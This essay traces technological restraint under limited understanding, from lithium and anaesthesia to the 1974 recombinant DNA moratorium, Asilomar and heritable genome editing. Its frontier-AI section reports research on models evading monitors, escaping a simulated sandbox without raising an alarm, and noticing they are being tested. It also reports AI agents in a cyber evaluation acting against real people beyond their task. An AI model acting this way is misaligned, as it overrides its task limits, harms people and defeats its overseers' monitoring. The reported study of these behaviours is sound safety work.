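# Holding Back Powerful Technologies That Their Developers Do Not Fully Understand

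## What restraint means and why limited understanding alone rarely produces it

Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that one could develop or use and has reason to want. A laboratory that shelves an experiment it expects to succeed is showing restraint, but a company that drops a product nobody would buy is making an ordinary business decision. Governments, companies and scientists have held back weapons, aircraft, organisms and AI models for reasons ranging from cost to fear of disaster. Sometimes they hold back because the developers cannot predict what the technology will do.

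Restraint can apply to research, which finds out whether and how something works, to development, which turns the finding into something usable, or to deployment, which puts it into real use. Knowledge can keep growing during a halt to deployment, but a halt to research also stops work that might show the danger to be imaginary. A developer may delay, or may release the technology only to chosen users or with some functions switched off. A moratorium is a stop, agreed or imposed, that lasts for a stated period or until a stated condition holds. Its exit condition is the evidence or event that should end it, which permanent renunciation lacks. Restraint is unilateral if rivals remain free to continue, and coordinated if several rivals accept it together.

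Restraint is more common in history than most people assume. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines it more narrowly, as withholding a technology indefinitely, and still lists many cases. States considered or began some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Maas argues that such cases are forgotten because unbuilt weapons get less attention than existing ones. But Maas finds that only a few cases involved real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure. Others resulted from expense, redundancy, infighting between agencies or diplomatic haggling. Nor was limited understanding the obvious problem with most of these weapons, since states had a fair idea of what an atomic bomb would do.

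### Four things developers may not know

People who say that nobody understands a technology can mean several things, but often they mean that nobody knows how it works. According to the leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil, its mechanism "is unknown", yet regulators approved it and doctors prescribe it widely. Jonathan Zittrain's 2019 essay *Intellectual Debt* uses modafinil to show that a product can come into wide use without an explanation of its mechanism.

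Developers can also lack knowledge of how a technology behaves outside the conditions they have tested. Google's engineers knew how they had built their image-recognition system, and it labelled ordinary photographs very well. Students at MIT then altered the pixels of a cat photograph in a way the human eye could not detect, and the system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle from every angle.

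Developers may also fail to foresee the effects of wide use, even when every part of a system is easy to understand. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies on Amazon for $1.7 million. One seller set its price at 99.83% of a competitor's, and the competitor set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.27 each round, enough to take a $50 book past a million dollars in six weeks of daily updates. Zittrain expects thousands of interacting machine-learning systems to be far less predictable than two one-line formulas.

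The probability of catastrophe is also hard to estimate. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but no comparable record existed for catastrophes caused by AI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described the dispute over whether training might give AI systems a tendency to deceive people or seek power. He wrote that the case rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable, and that he sympathised with both reactions.

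These gaps can occur separately, as the modafinil and Amazon cases show in opposite ways. For decisions about holding back a technology, "limited understanding" is most useful when it means being unable to predict what the technology will do in untested conditions or what its use will lead to. Not knowing how a technology works matters mainly when it prevents such predictions, and in medicine it often has not done so.

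### Medicines without a mechanism

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is a clear example of a technology whose developer did not fully understand it. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade first reported on it about 75 years ago, after treating about a dozen patients with mania. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the discovery a comedy of errors because Cade reasoned from theories about uric acid that later proved completely false, and his injections probably quietened his rodents by causing them pain. Cade later banned the drug in his own hospital.

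A new instrument, the flame spectrometer, rescued lithium by making it easy to measure the drug in the blood. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou showed in dogs that lithium was safe as long as doctors monitored blood levels and kept them within a range he had found by experiment. Critics attacked the controlled trial he published in 1970, and their attacks delayed British and American use, but the dispute Belmaker describes was about Schou's methods and whether they proved that lithium worked. The lack of a known mechanism did not cause the delay. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, review possible mechanisms from cell signalling to biological rhythms and conclude that nobody has yet fully explained how lithium works.

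General anaesthesia has been in use for longer and on a far larger scale. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* traces the search for a mechanism from William Morton's success with ether in 1846. Meyer and Overton's work of 1900 prompted the theory that anaesthetics act on fats, and later researchers turned to proteins and then to circuits of nerve cells. More than 300 million patients a year now receive a general anaesthetic (Ding, Liu and colleagues, *Windows to Consciousness*, 2025), but precisely how the drugs affect consciousness remains unclear. They all cause unconsciousness, even though they differ widely in chemical structure and in the molecules they bind to.

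Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for the practice of accepting answers that work without looking for the theory behind them. He adapted it from "technical debt", the engineers' term for quick fixes that make a system harder to change later. Sometimes the theory comes later. Aspirin dates from 1897, but its explanation dates from 1995 and gave researchers leads towards better painkillers. Zittrain argues that machine learning spreads this habit, long established in drug discovery, to a vast number of other fields because it also produces useful answers without a theory.

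The debt creates risks because, without a theory, it is hard to predict how something will cope with unusual situations, including those that an attacker designs. Products of unknown mechanism also interact, and the number of tests needed to catch bad interactions grows exponentially with the number of products. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs but more than a million possible combinations. In practice, Zittrain notes, doctors discover many interactions only after a drug is on the market and patients have been harmed. He also worries that companies will be content with answers and keep their data private, preventing the academics who might supply the theory from doing so. When a theory's predictions start to fail, people know that something has changed, but a record of success alone gives them no such warning.

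Yet his remedy is a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, and independent custody of some hidden data sets and algorithms, so that researchers can address the riskiest debts first. He writes that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. Regulators and patients largely accept such drugs too. When ignorance of how a product works does block it, the cause is usually an existing rule. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law keeps opaque models out by requiring lenders to explain their decisions.

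### When testing cannot stand in for understanding

Anaesthetics suit trial and error unusually well. They act quickly and wear off, and a doctor is there to adjust the dose. If a drug trial goes badly, the harm falls on the participants, and the investigators can stop the trial. These conditions allowed testing to take the place of understanding, but not all technologies share them.

Irreversible harm is the most obvious obstacle to learning from mistakes, which works only when people can contain the mistakes. If an organism might multiply outside the laboratory, a failed field test could itself cause such harm, however carefully the results were recorded.

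Tests may also fail to resemble actual use, and lithium is again an example. Lithium chloride tastes salty, and cardiologists recommended it to patients with heart failure as a substitute for table salt. A wave of fatal poisonings followed around the world, and doctors condemned the practice. Schou later gave the same substance safely because he measured blood levels, which patients salting their own food did not do. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for inputs that testers missed. Companies put filters on AI models to stop them from giving out dangerous information, but Amodei observes that the only way to learn of a "jailbreak", a trick that gets round such filters, is to find one.

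A third difficulty is that systems change after testing, so the results can become outdated. Machine-learning models lose accuracy as their training data become outdated, and engineers build them into larger systems and then forget about them. Some severe failures are also so rare that no practical amount of testing would reveal them.

Understanding helps in all these situations because it lets people predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried. An engineer who knows why a beam holds can estimate the load that would break it without testing it to failure. Someone who knows only that the last hundred beams held has much less basis for an estimate.

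Timing also makes restraint difficult. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) summarises it. Early in a technology's life, control would be easy, but people know too little about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and difficult. The dilemma is most severe when knowledge comes mainly from use. If laboratory work or theory can expose a danger in advance, there is a period when stopping is both easy and justified. Intellectual debt shortens that period, because a developer who has skipped the theory must wait for experience to reveal the danger.

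Limited understanding rarely produces restraint on its own, largely because the ignorance that justifies caution also deprives cautious people of evidence. Amodei argues that because nobody can see inside AI models, nobody can find definitive proof that they are dangerous, which makes it hard to rally support for doing anything about the danger. The benefits, meanwhile, are visible from the first day. Whether it is worth waiting for better knowledge is a separate question, and the answer depends on rivals as well as on the risk.

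### How well developers understand frontier models

Developers understand unusually little about the internal mechanisms of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Programmers write the rules that a conventional program follows, but a training algorithm shapes a frontier model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers so that its outputs score better on examples or against a reward. Training can preserve any internal procedure that scores well, including one that nobody specified or would have chosen, and that procedure may produce unintended behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

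In April 2025 Amodei wrote that developers had no precise idea why a model chose one word over another, and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Anaesthesia may be a counterexample, since doctors have long used general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. He was more convincing in arguing that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, much as asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one reveals little. He therefore put his hopes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model, and could follow some short chains of reasoning, such as the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion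 concepts or more, so they had found perhaps three per cent of the total. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

He found it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how very powerful systems work, but he did not propose stopping the technology's progress, which he thought impossible. He recommended more research, disclosure rules for companies, and limits on chip exports to China that might give the democracies an extra year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

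An easier way of checking on AI models is getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text known as the chain of thought, and developers use other AI models to read it and to watch the actions that follow. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. They added that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder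 to monitor* (2026), states that "Alignment is not solved," where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 gives the report's main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. A reader of a model's written reasoning can catch less when the model can do more without writing it down. In another experiment, the researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than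 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused the task, so it escaped silently in roughly one run in six overall. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That result bears more directly on whether tests resemble use, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently during it.

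OpenAI researchers Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. The team calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but still concludes that the trend will continue and models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. OpenAI has made monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

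In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight of AI might degrade. AISI continued testing. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had, in a small number of runs, used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set out three changes to make before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of each evaluation, and a review of how it designs evaluations. It did not also require an explanation of why the agents had acted as they did. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made all three changes and could restart most of its evaluation work.

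## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium of 1974 and how it was lifted

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA because nobody could predict what the resulting organisms would do. Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting a stretch of DNA out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They planned to put the joined DNA into bacteria, which multiply, so an escape from the laboratory might be impossible to reverse.

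### What the new method made possible

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University made the first recombinant molecules by joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The procedure required six enzymes. Janet Mertz, then a graduate student there, recalls in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that probably no other laboratory had all six. She found a way to do it with two, which she thought made it simple enough for a bright high-school student.

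The key enzyme, EcoRI, cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used it to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* took up the hybrid and copied it as the bacteria multiplied. Within a year they had copied toad genes the same way. In principle, biologists could now use bacteria to copy a gene from any species, which would let them study animal genes one at a time and perhaps manufacture drugs such as insulin.

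The alarm had started earlier, over an experiment that Mertz planned but never did. In June 1971, during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, she described her plan to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the combination might cause cancer in people, as he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). For that to happen, the bacteria would have to escape and survive in someone's gut, or pass their plasmids to hardier bacteria that could. The viral DNA would then have to enter human cells and make them cancerous, and nobody could estimate the probability of any of these steps.

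Several million people had received polio vaccine in the years when SV40 contaminated some batches, and *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. This was reassuring, but a dose of virus in a vaccine is a poor guide to the risk from viral DNA inside a bacterium that keeps copying it.

Berg was furious when Pollack telephoned him, but he changed his mind after consulting friends and colleagues. He later said that he would have accepted the risk for himself but doubted that he had the right to accept it for the people around him. He dropped the experiment at the end of 1971, but his unilateral restraint did not stop anyone else. By 1974 other scientists were asking for plasmids to carry out just the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and Berg was shocked.

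### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the new method at a scientific meeting in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to look into the hazards. The academy chose Berg to lead a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

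- Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

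The committee asked researchers to weigh carefully any plan to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, because animal cells often contain sequences shared with tumour viruses. It did not ask them to stop such work, so much of the field could carry on.

The committee asked scientists to wait until someone had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory group, and called for an international meeting early in 1975, where people would discuss ending the pause. It did not set a test that the organisms had to pass before the pause could end.

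The letter had no legal force, and its signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Some scientists resented it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, called it pompous, partly because a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it appear to ban his long-standing research. By contrast, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped his ongoing experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Despite the protests, scientists "universally observed" the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

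### Asilomar and the end of the pause

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

Knowledge of the hazards had barely changed. Biological containment, an idea that the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed there, made agreement possible. It meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A group of participants stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus carrier by morning. The scientists were thus relying on the second alternative condition for lifting the moratorium, partly before it had been met, since the safer strains were still under development.

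A panel of lawyers then spent an evening discussing negligence and liability, which frightened the participants. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

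*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and set out four levels. Work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Work with random fragments of mammalian DNA needed weakened bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory, with air pressure kept low so that air flowed inwards. The highest level added air locks and showers. The statement still ruled out some experiments: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

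Berg and colleagues admitted that the first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They did not know how well laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, or whether added DNA would help or hinder them. They gave research on these questions high priority, but warned that molecular biologists did not normally do it and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. Molecular biologists, who wanted the rules relaxed, would therefore have to rely largely on people outside their field for the evidence needed to relax them.

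### Grants, guidelines and a city council

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting closed. On 23 June 1976 the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued full guidelines. They were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, as the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* states. They graded laboratories by security, from P1, the lowest level, to P4, and separately graded bacteria by how weak they were.

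Fredrickson chose guidelines over law because he could revise them more easily. The guidelines had force because the NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the research, and a scientist who broke the rules could lose grants. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without authorisation, the NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

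Companies did not depend on these grants. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) says they followed the guidelines voluntarily, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes their compliance to pressure from the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, but could not agree on any of them.

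Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, acted without waiting for Congress. Harvard's plan for a special laboratory had alarmed residents, and on 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at levels P3 and P4. Activists in Boston's Science for the People group thought this too narrow. Their *Current Opinion* (1976) pointed out that experiments classed as less dangerous could continue with almost no physical barriers, although nobody had measured the difference in danger. The council later extended the ban by three months, as Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*.

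Meanwhile a board of residents, including a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, heard arguments from both sides. Cambridge Day reports that none of them had experience of biology research and that they unanimously advised letting the work go ahead under conditions. The council then voted nine to none to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, set fines of $200 a day, required weakened bacteria for all P3 work, and banned anything riskier. The board had reached much the same answer as the scientists at Asilomar, but the ordinance gave it the force of law and added a local committee to inspect laboratories.

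### How the evidence came in

By 1977 there were several reasons to think recombinant DNA research was less dangerous than feared. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that year, specialists concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* most laboratories used, posed no serious risk of becoming a dangerous gut pathogen, because decades in the laboratory had left it unable to colonise a normal human intestine. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions which animal cells edit out and bacteria cannot, so many animal genes would not work if inserted unaltered into a bacterium. By then researchers had carried out more than 250 recombinant DNA studies without any sign of harm, and some signatories of the 1974 letter were saying they had exaggerated the danger.

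But an absence of accidents is weak evidence about rare events. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH tested directly whether bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, because it infects mice so readily that even a tiny dose leaves detectable antibodies in the blood. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and put the plasmids into weakened *E. coli*. They then fed the living bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and looked for signs of polyoma infection.

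The mice that received these bacteria did not become infected. The team also put the viral DNA into a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phage carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end could infect mice when injected, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Putting the virus's DNA into bacteria had made it much less infectious, but had not eliminated the risk in every arrangement. The researchers published the results in 1979. They could not rule out every hazard on the Asilomar list, because they had tested only one virus and a few carriers, and had looked for infection rather than cancer over a lifetime. But they had tested something very close to Pollack's original scenario, under conditions that favoured infection.

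The NIH loosened the rules in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 eased the requirements for *E. coli* and gave researchers' own institutions more responsibility for enforcement. A year later the NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which was used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

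The guidelines were relaxed more slowly than they might have been. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, blames the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines, which made proposals to change them look like breaches of a fixed code. By 1979 even Singer, an early advocate of caution, worried that relaxation was taking too long. Fredrickson complained that the containment rules had "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to find out the actual risks. The polyoma work, for example, needed one of the country's few maximum-containment laboratories. The Asilomar scientists had called for this kind of evidence in 1975 and waited about four years for its publication.

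### Release into the open air

All of this concerned organisms that scientists meant to keep indoors. The 1976 guidelines barred deliberate release into the environment. The NIH kept the ban in 1978 but allowed its director to grant exceptions, and it received three requests for field tests between 1980 and 1983, according to the National Academies. The Asilomar approach offered little help with organisms meant for release, because a bacterium made safe by being unable to survive outside the laboratory is useless on a farm.

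One request came from Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos at the University of California, Berkeley. A common leaf bacterium, *Pseudomonas syringae*, makes a protein around which ice crystals form, so crops carrying the bacterium suffer frost damage at temperatures they could otherwise survive. They deleted the gene for the protein and proposed to spray the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants, where they might crowd out the ordinary kind. They had added no foreign gene, and bacteria lacking the protein already existed in nature, but nobody had shown what would happen if people spread them over whole fields.

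The NIH approved the ice-minus field trial in 1983. Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, and several environmental groups sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the trial. An appeals court upheld that order in 1985, finding that the NIH had not adequately considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the test plot. The judges wanted the agency to examine this obvious question and record its answer, as environmental law required. They did not decide that ice-minus was dangerous, and they lifted a wider ban on NIH approvals of other field tests.

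The Environmental Protection Agency took over the reviews. In April 1987 the company Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed ice-minus on strawberries in California, after intruders had torn up many of the plants, and Lindow's potato trial followed within days. The tests found no environmental harm, but the product never reached the market. The court case and the reviews had delayed one small field trial for nearly four years, while the moratorium on laboratory work had lasted seven months.

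### How good a model is it?

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* calls Asilomar "a byword" for scientists reaching consensus on a difficult question. In 2017, AI researchers chose the same conference centre to draw up principles that the 2023 open letter on pausing AI cited. Asilomar's fame is deserved, because a few respected people persuaded an entire competitive field to stop without any law requiring it. But the circumstances were unusually favourable.

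Stopping required little sacrifice. The pause was short, it covered only some experiments, and nobody yet had a product to sell, although Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines together set the research back by two or three years at most. Some researchers lost more than others. Mertz lost a project she had nearly finished, and laboratories had to find secure facilities, which were scarce and expensive. Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). The moratorium tells us little about whether scientists would have accepted a long halt. Grace similarly argues that a complete stop would have been a vast sacrifice, so the success of a much smaller one is not very informative.

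Critics also objected that scientists were judging their own work. Berg settled the invitation list himself, and nearly all the voting participants were molecular biologists. When Anderson asked one panel at Asilomar which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. Science for the People circulated an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later argued that the NIH should not regulate research it funded.

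Walters accepts that separating the two roles has theoretical advantages, but argues that the arrangement worked because the committee met in public and, from late 1978, included more outsiders. The Cambridge board's decision is better support for this defence. The board did not depend on NIH grants and its members had no careers at stake, but it also decided that the research could continue, which makes the scientists' similar judgement look less self-serving.

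The narrow agenda is harder to defend. The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, though scientists were aware of both subjects. An earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, had touched on the ethics of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, and one of the 1975 working groups recommended an international ban on military uses. When a Soviet delegate spoke at the end of the conference about an undivided scientific community in a divided world, his government was building a vast secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics.

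A practical reply is that the participants could agree because they kept to a technical question. Grace notes that a similar process for stem-cell research failed because the disputes there were not scientific. But a narrow agenda can also leave people thinking they have dealt with the whole danger. The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025, set a broader agenda that included biological weapons and organisms designed for use outside containment, and they invited ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists.

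Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to see what it could teach people preparing for risks from AI, and asked whether the scientists of 1975 had predicted well. The dangers they feared turned out to be "close to non-existent". Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this, and Grace found neither strong evidence that disaster had been close nor a strong argument for safety that they ought to have seen. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can still reasonably guard against it, so the lack of disasters does not prove the caution mistaken. Walters goes further and calls the caution prudent, since nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm.

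Grace also found little sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers more than a few years away; the participants were busy with experiments that were already possible. It is also unclear whether the safeguards would have been enough had the danger been real. The specially weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. Grace gives a hypothetical example in which organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if it can destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month.

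## Heritable human genome editing: a norm broken once and now under commercial pressure

The organisers of Asilomar left the genetic engineering of people off their agenda. Forty years later, biologists had found a cheap way to alter chosen genes in living human cells, which prompted an international summit on the subject. Two of the Asilomar organisers, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, sat on its committee, which concluded that using the method to make children would be irresponsible for the time being. Most scientists have kept to that judgement, but one used the method to make children, and since 2025 companies have openly planned to edit embryos.

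### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

CRISPR gene editing dates from 2012. It usually combines Cas9, a protein that cuts both strands of DNA, with a short piece of RNA that guides it to a matching sequence. The cell then mends the cut, often with a small error that disables the gene. In somatic editing, doctors alter body cells that play no part in reproduction, such as blood cells. The American drug regulator, the FDA, approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023. Patients can consent to such treatment, and their children do not inherit any genetic mistakes it causes.

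Heritable editing alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the change can reach every cell of the child, including those that will produce the next generation. *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), a statement by the organisers of a National Academies summit, points out that such changes would be hard to remove from the human population and would not stay within one country. They would spread far more slowly than an escaped bacterium, since human generations are decades apart, but there would be no ethical way to remove them.

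Researchers cannot yet predict the result of an edit with much confidence. A guide RNA may match more than one place in the genome, so Cas9 can cut at unintended sites. If Cas9 acts after the embryo has begun copying its DNA, some cells may carry the edit and others not, a condition called mosaicism. Fertility clinics test an embryo by removing a few cells from its outer layer, but in a mosaic embryo those cells do not reliably show which edits the other cells carry.

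Other effects would take years to appear. A variant that is harmless in one person may harm someone with different genes or a different environment. The bioethicist Ana Iltis told the *New York Times* that some harms might not be evident until after birth (Zimmer, 2026). Experiments on embryos in a dish cannot rule out such harms, so somebody would have to create the first children before the most important evidence existed.

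### The chromosome that went missing

In 2017 Ma and colleagues reported correcting, in human embryos, a mutation that causes heart disease. They cut the father's faulty copy of the gene, and afterwards many embryos showed only the mother's healthy version. The team inferred that these embryos had used her copy as a template for the repair.

Zuccaro, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Reading frame restoration at the EYS locus, and allele-specific chromosome removal*, studied the effects of a similar cut in another gene. They used sperm from a man who was blind because both his copies of the gene EYS, on chromosome 6, lacked a single DNA letter. The eggs came from donors with a healthy version. The guide RNA matched the mutated version, so Cas9 would cut the father's chromosome and mostly spare the mother's. The researchers injected Cas9 either together with the sperm or later, into both cells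 of two-cell embryos. They then checked the site of the cut and markers along the whole chromosome where the parents' DNA differed.

After injection at fertilisation, about half the embryos had rejoined the cut ends, usually in a way that made the gene readable again. The other half had lost part or all of the father's chromosome 6, but they looked healthy when the team tested only the target site, because the test found only the mother's version of the gene. Across both kinds of injection, all 19 samples that lacked the father's version and the markers beside it had abnormalities in his chromosome. The one exception was an embryo examined before its first division, when a broken chromosome can still look whole. Only 3 of 45 samples from the embryos injected at the two-cell stage showed possible signs of the repair that Ma's team had inferred.

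The damage did not stop early growth. Ten of 18 eggs injected at fertilisation, a normal proportion, reached the blastocyst stage, when an embryo is about five or six days old. Two of those blastocysts had lost paternal DNA, and both died when the researchers tried to grow stem cells from them. A clinic that relied on an embryo's appearance and a test of the target site could have chosen one of them for a pregnancy.

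This was a small experiment on one gene, and EYS lies near the centromere, the part of a chromosome that cells use to separate its copies when they divide. Turocy, Jerabek and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric attrition and secondary chromosome destabilization after double-strand breaks*, extended the work to chromosomes 16 and X. They found chromosome loss in at least one cell in 24 of 27 embryos, and one of their guides also cut an unintended site on chromosome 17. They too targeted sites near the centromeres, so this rate can't be taken as an estimate for the whole genome. But the review *Unintended CRISPR-Cas9 editing outcomes* describes damage farther from the centromere as well. In an experiment on another gene on chromosome 6, 16% of cells had lost stretches of DNA from 4,000 to at least 20,000 letters long.

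Dieter Egli, who led the EYS study, said in Columbia University's *Study Identifies Pitfall for Correcting Mutations in Human Embryos with CRISPR* that he doubted anyone would have tried CRISPR on embryos in the clinic if people had known the study's results two years earlier. By the time he said this, someone had already tried it, against much advice.

### Two conditions, and the man who ignored them

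The US, British and Chinese academies of science were among the hosts of the December 2015 summit in Washington. Its organisers encouraged research on embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. They said clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also wanted regulators to oversee any clinical use, and asked for regular review of their position.

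The biologists of 1974 could work on containment themselves, but nobody can measure a broad societal consensus or has the authority to declare that one exists. The organisers also had no power to enforce their conclusion, and left each country to regulate its own scientists.

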